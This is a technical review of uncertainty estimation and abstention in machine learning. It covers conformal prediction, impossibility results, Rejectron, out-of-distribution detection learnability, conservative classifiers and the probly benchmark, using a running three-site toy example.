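Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe split conformal prediction for outcomes that are numbers, such as a change in blood pressure. The version for a classifier has four steps:

1. Train the classifier on part of the data and keep the rest for calibration.
2. Give each calibration case a score that is high when the classifier does badly. A common choice is 1 minus the probability of the correct class.
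3. Choose a coverage level, such as 80%. Sort the n calibration scores and take the one at position 0.8 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the cut-off.
4. For a new input, return every class whose score would be no higher than the cut-off.

Suppose nine calibration photographs of cats, dogs and foxes have scores of 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.19, 0.26, 0.38, 0.60 and 0.85. The position is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the cut-off is the eighth score, 0.60, and the set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.40. If a new photograph gets 0.50 for "cat", 0.45 for "dog" and 0.05 for "fox", the method returns "cat or dog". If the probabilities are instead 0.38, 0.34 and 0.28, the set is empty.

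The proof requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning every order of the ten cases is equally likely. This is true if they are independent draws from one distribution. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. The set contains the correct class if the score takes one of the lowest eight places, which has a probability of 80%. This guarantee holds however inaccurate the classifier is, because the proof uses only the ranking. At a coverage level of 95%, the position would be 9.5, rounded up to 10, but there are only nine calibration scores, so the method must return all three classes every time.

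We could treat any set that doesn't contain exactly one class as an abstention, but the coverage guarantee doesn't limit the error rate of the remaining answers. Suppose a two-class method returns both classes for half of all inputs and a single class for the other half. If 20% of the single answers are wrong, its coverage is still 90%.

For the three-site model, we can calibrate on 300 new cases with the same class frequencies. The scores are 0.02 for 196 cases, 0.5 for 100 and 0.98 for 4. For 90% coverage, the cut-off is the 271st smallest score, which is 0.5. The method sensibly returns both classes at x = 0, but it returns only class 1 at x = 2 and x = 40. The guarantee doesn't cover those last two answers, because no calibration case comes from either point.

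### Coverage at each input

Adding calibration cases from a sparse region doesn't necessarily help. Suppose 10% of all inputs come from the region and the method misses the correct class for every one of them. If it includes the correct class for all the others, its coverage is still 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 0% = 90%. Barber and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25.

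This can happen in the three-site example. Suppose 8% of all cases, including the calibration cases, come from x = 2 and belong to class 0, while the rest come equally from the three sites. With plenty of calibration data, the cut-off for 90% coverage stays at 0.5. At x = 2 the method returns only class 1, which is always wrong, but its overall coverage is 90.8%.

We would prefer a method with a fixed coverage, such as 95%, at each input. Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that no useful method can guarantee this for every possible distribution. For numerical outcomes, the prediction intervals must have infinite expected length at almost every input, except inputs that occur with positive probability. This is because, when inputs vary continuously, a new input almost never equals an earlier one, and the outcomes at that exact input could be completely different from those nearby.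 A method can meet the requirement by returning the set of all possible values with probability 95% and the empty set otherwise, but its output then contains no information about the outcome.

Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee is possible, with 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. Any method with 99.5% overall coverage meets this guarantee, because it misses only 0.5% of cases, and even if all of these fall in one such group, they are at most 5% of it. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can give essentially shorter intervals on average if the guarantee must hold for any distribution and a finite number of examples, and no single input value has positive probability. If we assume that outcomes change smoothly with the input, coverage at each input becomes achievable as the data grow.

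*Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for inference about the mean outcome at an input. When the labels are 0 and 1, that mean is the probability of class 1, which is what we want to know at x = 2.

We can give a useful guarantee for groups defined in advance, such as age bands, by calibrating each group separately. For 90% coverage, a group needs at least nine calibration cases, and with fewer the method must return every class. In the three-site example, a group of inputs above 10 has no calibration cases, so the method returns both classes at x = 40. If the group instead includes all inputs above 1, the 100 cases at x = 4 set the cut-off, and the method returns only class 1 at x = 40. The guarantee holds for both groupings because it applies to the average over each group.

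Barber and colleagues also analysed large collections of overlapping groups, using the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points from which a collection can pick out every possible subset. If the collection's VC dimension is small compared with the number of examples, the intervals can be nearly as short as if we knew the distribution. If it is too large, the earlier limit applies. For example, the collection of all balls in the 784-dimensional space of MNIST images has a VC dimension of 785. With 391 examples or fewer, guaranteeing coverage in every sufficiently large ball is as hard as guaranteeing it in every group of that size.

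### Answering only when all consistent hypotheses agree

We can avoid wrong answers altogether if we know that the correct rule belongs to a certain family and the labels contain no noise. The learner keeps every rule in the family that fits the data, a set called the version space, and answers only when all these rules agree. One of them is correct, so a unanimous answer must be correct too. If two of them disagree, either could be correct, so no learner could answer without risking a mistake. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) studied this approach under the name "perfect selective classification".

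Suppose the correct rule is a threshold t, with class 1 above t and class 0 below it. The separable version of the three-site data has only class 0 at x = −4, only class 1 at x = 4 and no middle site. Any threshold between −4 and 4 fits, so the learner abstains exactly between these two nearest opposite labels. It abstains at x = 2 and answers class 1 at x = 40. If someone then labels x = 2 as class 1, the learner abstains only between −4 and 2.

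The answer at x = 40 is certain only because we assumed a single threshold. If class 1 could instead occupy any interval, the interval containing x = 4 might end before or after that point, so the learner would abstain at x = 40.

| Family of rules | x = −10 | x = 2 | x = 4 | x = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Class 0 | Abstain | Class 1 | Class 1 |
| Class 1 is an interval | Class 0 | Abstain | Class 1 | Abstain |
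| Any function | Abstain | Abstain | Class 1 | Abstain |

Large neural networks are close to the case in the last row, because they can fit the training labels and still give either answer at almost any other input. A learner that answers only when all such networks agree would abstain almost everywhere, even on a new 7 that closely resembles hundreds of training examples.

Noise is also a problem because it can leave the version space empty. The original three-site data contain both classes at every site, so no rule that gives each input one class fits them.

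With noise-free labels and random inputs, the region where a threshold learner abstains shrinks quickly as examples are added. If the inputs are drawn uniformly from a range and the threshold is near the middle, this region averages about 2/(n + 1) of the range after n labelled examples, or 2% after 99. But this fast shrinkage doesn't extend far beyond thresholds. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) cites a 1990 result by Kivinen that learning rectangles without any errors takes exponentially many examples, even with uniformly distributed inputs.

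"Knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning, which Li, Littman and Walsh introduced in 2008, allows inputs to arrive in any order. For each input, the learner must either give an accurate answer or output "I don't know" and receive the label. The aim is to limit the total number of abstentions. With a finite list of possible rules and noise-free labels, the learner can do this by abstaining only when the remaining rules disagree. Each label it receives then eliminates at least one rule, so with eight possible thresholds, it abstains at most seven times.

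If the threshold can be any number, there is no limit on how many times the learner may abstain. Suppose the true threshold is 0 and the inputs after −4 and 4 are 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on. Each new input falls between the inputs already seen on either side of the threshold, so the learner abstains every time. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that intervals on a line are impossible to learn in this setting for a similar reason. *Ambiguity Detection*, an early version of Turner's proposal to penalise volume, notes that no efficient KWIK algorithms are known for families as complex as neural networks.

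### Using unlabelled test inputs

Goldwasser and colleagues found that a learner can do much better if it sees a batch of unlabelled test inputs before deciding where to abstain. These inputs can come from any distribution, and an adversary who knows the classifier can even choose them. The family of rules must still contain the correct one, which must be the same for training and test inputs. Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

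1. Train a classifier h on the labelled examples.
2. Find another rule in the family that agrees with h on the training examples and disagrees with it on as many of the remaining test inputs as possible.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the test batch, reject every input on which they disagree and return to step 2. Otherwise, stop and answer the remaining inputs with h.

Suppose h has a threshold of 0 and we have labels only at x = −4 and x = 4. A batch of 1,000 test inputs contains 700 at these two points, 200 at x = 2 and 100 at x = 40, and ε is 0.05. A threshold of 3 also fits the training data but disagrees with h on the 200 inputs at x = 2, or 20% of the batch. Rejectron therefore rejects everything between 0 and 3. No other threshold that fits the training data disagrees with h on the remaining inputs, so Rejectron stops and answers class 1 at x = 40. If the batch had contained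 only 20 inputs at x = 2, Rejectron would have answered those too, because they could add at most 2 percentage points to the error rate.

The correct rule always fits the training data, so step 2 considers it. When Rejectron stops, h therefore disagrees with the correct rule on at most a share ε of the batch. Rejectron also never rejects a training example, which limits how often it rejects new inputs from the training distribution.

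For a family with VC dimension d, n labelled training examples and n unlabelled test inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that with probability 1 − δ, the error rate on future test inputs is at most 2ε and the rejection rate on inputs from the training distribution is at most ε, where

ε = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n

For thresholds, which have a VC dimension of 1, a million examples of each kind and δ = 0.01 give limits of 2.2% on errors and 1.1% on rejections. For a family with a VC dimension of one million, we would need about 160 million examples of each kind before ε falls below 1, so the formula is of little use for large networks. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that no method can improve much on the square root in this formula for every family.

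Rejectron's guarantees can't limit how many test inputs it rejects, because the test distribution may have nothing in common with the training distribution. Noise also weakens the guarantees. If all we know is that some rule in the family has an error rate of at most 2% on both distributions, no method can guarantee that its error rate on test inputs and its rejection rate on inputs from the training distribution are both below √(0.02/8) = 5%.

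Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version on handwritten letters. They trained a classifier on eight lowercase letters, then trained a second one to tell the training images from the test images. They rejected inputs that looked too much like test images. In one test, half the images were capitals, and in another, half were slightly altered copies of images the first classifier had got wrong. With a suitable threshold, the method made few errors in both tests while rejecting few ordinary lowercase letters. SelectiveNet, a network trained to abstain, did very well on the capitals but misclassified the altered copies. Any method that ignores the test batch has this weakness, because an adversary who finds one accepted mistake can repeat it indefinitely.

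### When unfamiliar inputs are learnable

Rejectron looks for inputs whose labels the training data do not determine. Fang, Li and colleagues studied a different task, recognising inputs from outside the training distribution, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) and extended the work in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). In this task, the detector trains only on familiar data. The task is learnable if one algorithm, given enough data, can get arbitrarily close to the lowest error possible within its family of detectors, for every permitted pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions.

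Detecting unfamiliar inputs is not learnable if the familiar and unfamiliar distributions can be any pair. The two distributions may overlap, and the best decision in the overlap depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, which can't be determined from the training data. Ruling out overlap doesn't make the task learnable. Suppose the training data contain familiar inputs only at x = −4, 0 and 4. An input at x = 2 might be familiar but not yet seen, or it might be unfamiliar. The training data are the same in both cases, so a detector can't be right in both.

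For fully connected neural networks, Fang and colleagues proved that when there is no overlap, the task is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible images of the size used in MNIST.

Learning to detect unfamiliar inputs is more feasible if we restrict the possible distributions. For a finite list of familiar distributions, Fang and colleagues proved that detection is learnable exactly when, for each of them, a single detector can be nearly optimal both on the familiar data and on every unfamiliar distribution that may accompany it. They conclude that we shouldn't expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

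In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) let the amount of data needed depend on the familiar distribution. They show that even then, detection is not always learnable when the familiar and unfamiliar distributions don't overlap, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. Detection is learnable if every unfamiliar input lies more than a known distance τ from all familiar ones. The detector then accepts everything within τ of a training example and rejects everything else. Detection is also learnable if the familiar inputs fill a convex region and have a density, in which case the detector accepts everything inside the convex hull of the training examples.

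Applied to the sites in our example, these rules give different results:

| Assumption | x = 2 | x = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar inputs are more than 1 unit away | Reject | Reject |
| Unfamiliar inputs are more than 3 units away | Accept | Reject |
| Familiar inputs fill a single interval | Accept | Reject |

The familiar data alone don't determine τ, just as they don't determine the width of a radial basis function. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data and benchmarks satisfy assumptions like these.

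### Conservative classifiers

Jessica Taylor, who led the 2016 agenda that included inductive ambiguity identification, also proposed "conservative classifiers". *Ambiguity Detection* describes them as rejecting inputs from distributions too far from the training distribution. Unlike a VC bound, their guarantee doesn't depend on the family of rules. It assumes only that the average loss from using the classifier is at most 1 on the training distribution, although we don't know how this loss varies between inputs.

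Let p(x) be the probability of input x in training and q(x) the probability that the system assigns to it as the next input. In the worst case, all the cost is concentrated on a single input. That input can then have a cost of 1/p(x) without raising the training average above 1. If the system uses the classifier there with probability u(x), the expected cost is u(x) × q(x)/p(x). To keep this below a limit d for every input while using the classifier as often as possible, we set

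u(x) = the smaller of 1 and d × p(x)/q(x)

If the penalty for abstaining is k, the worst-case expected penalty is d plus k times the probability of abstaining, and we choose the d that minimizes this total.

Suppose each of the three sites supplies 33% of the training inputs and x = 2 supplies 1%, but the expected shares are 30% from each site and 10% from x = 2. If abstaining carries a loss of 5, the best d is 0.91. The system then always answers at the three sites, answers 9% of the time at x = 2, and never answers at x = 40, which has zero probability in training. Its worst-case loss is 1.36, compared with 10 if it always answered and 5 if it always abstained.

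This rule compares two densities, as Meinke and Hein's bound does, but its second density describes the inputs the system expects rather than chosen outliers. It therefore needs an accurate forecast of those inputs as well as a known training distribution. If the inputs include a date, every new input differs from the training data and the system will almost always abstain. The analysis also assumes that losses add up across decisions and that abstaining now doesn't change which inputs arrive later. Answering at random 9% of the time is hard to justify unless we take the worst case seriously.

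### Asking for help

A system that acts in the world also needs something safe to do when it abstains. Plaut, Zhu and Russell proved in 2025 that an agent can avoid catastrophic mistakes by asking a mentor for help. Over time, the agent's performance approaches the mentor's, and the share of decisions it asks about falls to zero. This requires a mentor who can always answer and an agent that can transfer what it learns to similar situations. Liaw and Plaut (2026) replaced the mentor with a fallback action known never to be catastrophic, such as doing nothing, but needed stronger assumptions.

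These results are part of a research agenda that assumes an agent's environment will inevitably change and aims to make agents recognise such changes and act cautiously. Bonagiri and colleagues (2025) tested a simple form of caution by telling language model agents that they could quit, and should if they couldn't rule out negative consequences. On a scale from 0 to 3, this raised the agents' average safety score by 0.4 and lowered their helpfulness by only 0.03.

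Recognising when to ask for help is harder if an unfamiliar situation looks normal. In the video game CoinRun, an agent trains on levels where the coin is always next to the right-hand wall, so it can't tell whether its goal is the coin or the wall. When the coin is placed elsewhere, every object on the screen is still familiar. Trinh and colleagues (2024) found that sophisticated OOD detection methods failed to recognise this change. A simple rule, asking for help after spending a while on a level without solving it, worked better.

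## Whether uncertainty about the label reveals an unfamiliar input

Moving the coin in CoinRun put the agent in a new situation without adding anything new to the screen. Li and colleagues argue that detectors built on classifiers often fail for a similar reason, whichever method they use. Their experiments on outliers, features and Bayesian last layers all support the general claim that a network trained only to tell its classes apart is unsuited to deciding whether an input came from a different distribution.

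### Two kinds of doubt

The argument has four steps:

1. Training rewards features that separate the training classes from each other. It doesn't reward features that would separate those classes from everything else.
2. An unfamiliar input can therefore share the features of one known class, even if it looks nothing like that class to a person.
3. The logits depend only on the features. If two inputs have the same features, they get the same class probabilities, and no score computed from either can separate them.
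4. A familiar input can have the features of several classes at once. The classifier is then unsure of the label although the input is ordinary.

Doubt about the label and doubt about the input's origin can therefore come apart in both directions.

| | Little doubt about the label | Much doubt about the label |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | x = 4 | x = 0, or a photograph that shows objects from two classes |
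| Unfamiliar input | x = 40, or a dog shown to a classifier of cars and trucks | An object with a few features of several classes |

Li and colleagues produced the dog example with a small network trained on the cars and trucks in CIFAR-10. The network confidently classified dogs as trucks, and its confidence scores for dogs had almost the same distribution as its scores for real trucks.

### Evidence from ImageNet

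Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, but the dataset gives each photograph only one label. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find these photographs, and several networks were much less certain about them than about other ImageNet photographs. The researchers then tried to distinguish the multi-object photographs from ImageNet-OOD, a collection of images of objects that belong to none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Scores based on the logits had an AUROC of only about 0.6.

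The opposite error occurred with photographs of striped textures. ImageNet has no such class, but the networks' outputs were about as certain for stripes as for familiar images, so the scores distinguished the two no better than chance.

Li and colleagues tested 14 networks on unfamiliar images from ImageNet-OOD, textures, and photographs of plants and animals. They set each threshold to accept 95% of familiar images. With the largest softmax probability as the score, the networks accepted 66.5% of the unfamiliar images on average. They also accepted more than 60% with each of three other scores computed from the logits, including entropy.

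Adding a feature distance to the confidence score didn't reliably improve detection. For some networks, the sum detected textures better than either score alone, but it had no clear advantage on ImageNet-OOD or on plants and animals. Both scores miss an unfamiliar image when its features are familiar.

### Whether broad training supplies the missing features

The first step of the argument is that a classifier may ignore information that its labels don't require. Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of a Failure*, found an extreme case of this in medical images. They trained networks to detect tumours in prostate tissue, using either infrared images or ordinary photographs of the same tissue after staining. The infrared images contained enough information to reconstruct the stained ones, and a classifier trained on these reconstructions was right on 83.2% of images from new patients,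 compared with 76.4% for a classifier trained directly on the infrared images.

Oh and colleagues then replaced each infrared image with its average spectrum, which removed all spatial structure, and retrained the network. Its accuracy on new patients changed by less than half a percentage point. They didn't test how well the network detected unfamiliar inputs, but if a network's answers hardly depend on the structure of the tissue, those answers can't reveal that the structure is abnormal.

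A network that separates 1,000 classes needs many more features than one that separates cars from trucks. Li and colleagues used a linear oracle to show that such features hold much information that existing scores don't use. The argument is therefore strongest for classifiers with a few similar classes.

Larger networks and broader training data help further. At the same 95% threshold, an 18-layer network accepted 83% to 86% of ImageNet-OOD images, depending on the score. The largest network tested, pretrained on images from across the internet, accepted 45% to 56%.

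Li and colleagues also compared 54 networks with different architectures and pretraining. Up to an ImageNet accuracy of about 75%, detection improved roughly in line with accuracy. Above that level, networks with similar accuracy differed more in detection, and the pretraining data mattered more. Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection of labelled photographs, were much better at detecting ImageNet-OOD images, although their accuracy was hardly different.

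The jump occurs because ImageNet-OOD is drawn from ImageNet-21K. Those networks had already learned to recognise the "unfamiliar" classes before the researchers fine-tuned them on the 1,000 familiar ones. Broad pretraining can therefore supply missing features, partly by making fewer things unfamiliar. This is useful in practice, but it gives no assurance about objects that are also missing from the pretraining data.

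### How accurate a warning has to be

Even for the largest network, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD, which Li and colleagues call irreducible, was more than 5%. An error of 5% means that the oracle ranks a random familiar image as more suspicious than a random unfamiliar one 5% of the time. The share of unfamiliar images that it accepts can be much higher. At that error rate, if the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images would accept about 25% of unfamiliar ones.

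A detector that misses most unfamiliar inputs can still improve a classifier's total score. Suppose 100 of 1,000 inputs belong to no known class, and the classifier is right on 90% of the others. As before, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4 and abstaining earns 0. A detector that accepts 95% of familiar inputs and 66.5% of unfamiliar ones withholds 45 answers on familiar inputs, worth 0.5 points each on average. It also prevents about 33 wrong answers on unfamiliar inputs, saving 4 points each. The net gain over answering every input is about 110 points.

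The result depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. If only one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, the same detector loses about 25 points to save 1.3. It breaks even when slightly under 2% of inputs are unfamiliar. The real loss is probably smaller, because the answers it withholds on familiar inputs are the least confident ones, which are more often wrong.

The evidence shows that confidence falls far short of the guarantee against significant mistakes that Taylor and colleagues wanted, though it doesn't show that confidence is useless as a warning. More data of the familiar kind wouldn't close that gap if the features still failed to separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones.

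### Origin or correctness

Users often care more about whether an answer is right than about whether the input is unfamiliar. When the input shows an object outside the list of classes, every answer is wrong. But a photograph from a new hospital, or a printed digit given to a classifier trained on handwritten ones, still has a correct class on the list, so the classifier can be right even though the input is unfamiliar.

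Li and colleagues make this distinction, pointing out that engineers design networks so that such changes don't affect the answer. A convolutional network, for example, applies the same weights across the whole image so that it can recognise an object wherever it appears. If this works, the class probabilities stay the same when the object moves, so they can't show that it has moved.

One of their own tests used BART, a language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Its training sentences came from many genres, and the unfamiliar ones came only from image captions. A threshold on the scores that accepted 95% of familiar pairs also accepted at least 95% of the caption pairs, which is no better than chance. But the same three answers still apply to captions, so accepting a caption pair is the right decision if the model answers it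 correctly, which the detection rate alone doesn't measure.

Similarly, if only one label counts as correct for a photograph, it is reasonable to withhold an uncertain answer whether the photograph shows two known objects or one unknown object. Confidence is insufficient only if the user needs to tell these two cases apart, for example to decide whether to crop the picture or add a new class.

"Unfamiliar" also has no fixed meaning. Suppose dogs and cats are equally common in the training data, but the dogs belong to 1,000 breeds and the cats to 10. A model of how often each breed occurs rates a typical dog as 100 times as unusual as a typical cat, which doesn't help someone who wants to detect animals that are neither. Li and colleagues conclude that the user has to decide which differences matter, and that these may be hard to specify.

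One recommendation is to develop methods that estimate how likely an input is to have come from a different distribution than the training data. Such an estimate requires some assumption about what other inputs the classifier might receive, because the training data alone can't determine that likelihood.

Löhr and colleagues acknowledge the objection in their paper on CreWare and say they don't claim to resolve it. They reply that CreWare compares each input with the training examples, whereas an ensemble only measures disagreement among its members. This answers the part of the objection about confidence but not the part about features, because a dog whose features match those of trucks in the training data would still get a narrow range of probabilities.

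### One benchmark, several tasks

The *probly* benchmark shows how much the choice of task changes the ranking of methods. Hofman and colleagues used a 50-layer network on ImageNet for two of their tests. In the abstention test, they withheld the most uncertain answers first and scored each method by the average accuracy of the remaining answers as the share withheld rose from none to nearly all.

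OOD detection was measured by AUROC on four collections. The two "near" collections have classes meant to resemble ImageNet's, and the two "far" collections contain textures and photographs of plants and animals.

In active learning, the classifier starts with few labels and requests more for the inputs it is least certain about. Hofman and colleagues ran this test on CIFAR-10 and two tabular datasets, not on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 classifiers started with 1,000 labelled images and received 1,000 more in each of nine rounds. The score is their average accuracy over the rounds.

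| Method | Abstention | Near OOD | Far OOD | Active learning, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.815 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.914 | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.800 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.843 |
| Credal relative likelihood | 0.927 | 0.806 | 0.827 | 0.811 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.916 | 0.785 | 0.821 | 0.775 |
| DDU | 0.928 | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.819 |
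| SNGP | 0.892 | 0.752 | 0.767 | 0.739 |
| Evidential network | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.743 | 0.622 |
| PostNet | 0.879 | 0.547 | 0.564 | 0.796 |

Credal relative likelihood uses several networks whose likelihood on the training data is at least a chosen fraction of the best network's. The range of their predictions gives a set of plausible probabilities for each class. The evidential network is the one Sensoy and colleagues proposed.

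### Why the rankings differ

In the abstention test, every image comes from the same distribution as the training images. Most mistakes probably occur where classes overlap or where an image is close to a decision boundary. Both lower an ordinary network's confidence, so a second-order distribution adds little. The ensemble's small advantage may come partly from better predictions, since averaging several networks tends to correct some of their mistakes.

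The three-site example shows the same contrast. On new cases from the three sites, if we use the fitted curve to choose which answers to withhold, we withhold those at x = 0 first, which is the best possible order. The average accuracy over all rejection rates is 0.95, and an ensemble with the same class probabilities couldn't improve on that. But the curve's entropy is lower at x = 40 than at any of the sites, so its AUROC for detecting x = 40 is 0. For x = 2 the AUROC is 0.67, because the entropy there is higher than at x = −4 and x = 4 but lower than at x = 0. CreWare's ranges are wider at x = 2 and x = 40 than at any site, so their AUROC is 1 for both.

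Separately trained networks can agree on ImageNet photographs but disagree on textures, which would explain why the ensemble and credal relative likelihood do better on far images. On near images, the ensemble does barely better than a single network. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' argument, because every member can mistake a new class for a known one that shares its features.

Disagreement doesn't explain the ensemble's whole advantage, however. Temperature scaling raised the far AUROC from 0.779 to 0.803, more than half of the ensemble's gain, although it adds no information about how much data supports a prediction. With more than two classes, rescaling the logits can change how entropy ranks the inputs.

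DDU does well at abstention and reasonably well on far images, but its AUROC on near images, 0.681, is much lower than the single network's. It measures feature density, so it has difficulty with new classes whose features resemble those of known ones. Hofman and colleagues recommend ensembles for users who need good results on every task, and DDU for those who can train only one network. On this evidence, DDU would be a poor choice for detecting objects similar to the known classes.

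Evidential methods did worse than the single network on both ImageNet tasks. Hofman and colleagues link this poor detection to earlier criticism that evidential methods don't represent epistemic uncertainty faithfully. Labels don't determine how much evidence the network should output, and the penalty on misleading evidence can make an ambiguous but familiar image look unfamiliar, as it does at x = 0. This problem may be worse on ImageNet because it contains many ambiguous photographs. The gap was much smaller on CIFAR-10, where the evidential network had a far AUROC of 0.890, compared with 0.912 for a single network.

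### Detection as a test of ignorance

Researchers often judge estimates of epistemic uncertainty by how well they detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. The usual reason, given by Hofman and colleagues, is that an input from a distribution the network was not trained on is the prototypical case of ignorance. But a network can also have high epistemic uncertainty about familiar kinds of input, and an OOD detection test penalises any method that reports it.

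Suppose 10% of the familiar test images show kinds of objects with very few training examples. A score that gives these images the same high uncertainty as the unfamiliar ones, and all other familiar images low uncertainty, has an AUROC of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. A score that also gives the rare objects low uncertainty, as if they were well understood, has an AUROC of 1.

The result of the test also depends on how we measure disagreement. Hofman and colleagues repeated the comparison with a measure based on the error rate. This measure is zero whenever all the networks choose the same class. The ensemble's far AUROC fell from 0.820 to 0.758, below the single network's 0.779, even though its predictions had not changed. The choice of measure made little difference to abstention.

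Active learning is a more direct test, because epistemic uncertainty is supposed to show where more labels would help. The results were mixed. The ensemble scored highest on CIFAR-10, but it matched the single network's score even with randomly chosen new images, so most of its advantage came from better predictions.

On one of the data tables, every ensemble, Bayesian, evidential and credal method did worse than a single network trained on randomly chosen examples. Credal relative likelihood, the best method on near OOD images, scored at most 0.51 on this table, compared with 0.875 for random choice. Choosing examples by total uncertainty usually worked better than choosing them by epistemic uncertainty alone. Hofman and colleagues suggest that aleatoric uncertainty is high near decision boundaries, where labels are informative. They also say the poor results may be due to bad estimates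 of epistemic uncertainty rather than a fault in the idea of choosing examples by it.

### What the benchmark scores leave out

A good AUROC doesn't show that a reported range of probabilities is correct. Hofman and colleagues checked this with image collections in which many people had labelled each image, so the share of votes for each class approximates its true probability. On microscope images of mouse bone, the ranges from three credal methods contained these shares for fewer than 5% of the images. On a set of medical scans, the ranges from credal relative likelihood contained them for 83%, but these ranges were very wide. The test is strict because the bone images had only about 15 votes each, which makes the shares imprecise, but the low figures suggest that many of the ranges were too narrow or in the wrong place.

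The standard tests also give little information about how a classifier handles sparse regions within the training distribution. The OOD collections contain only new classes, so they don't test a known class in a rare form, such as the clear 7 in an unusual style. The abstention test can include such images, but they have little effect on its average score. Suppose 1% of test images come from a sparse region, the classifier gets half of them wrong, and its confidence there is about the same as elsewhere. Those mistakes lower the abstention score by about 0.005, which is less than the difference between a single network and an ensemble.

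To test whether uncertainty reveals an unfamiliar input, we could remove most examples of a known kind from the training data, measure the uncertainty about that kind, and then put the examples back. The uncertainty should fall as they return. Hofman and colleagues ran a related test on simulated loan applications, using a set of decision trees that learned from one case at a time. The first 2,000 applicants were at least 40 years old and earned at least $75,000, and all later ones were younger and earned less. The rule for approving loans stayed the same. Epistemic uncertainty rose slightly at the switch and soon fell as labels for the new group arrived. When the new group appeared gradually, epistemic uncertainty hardly changed.
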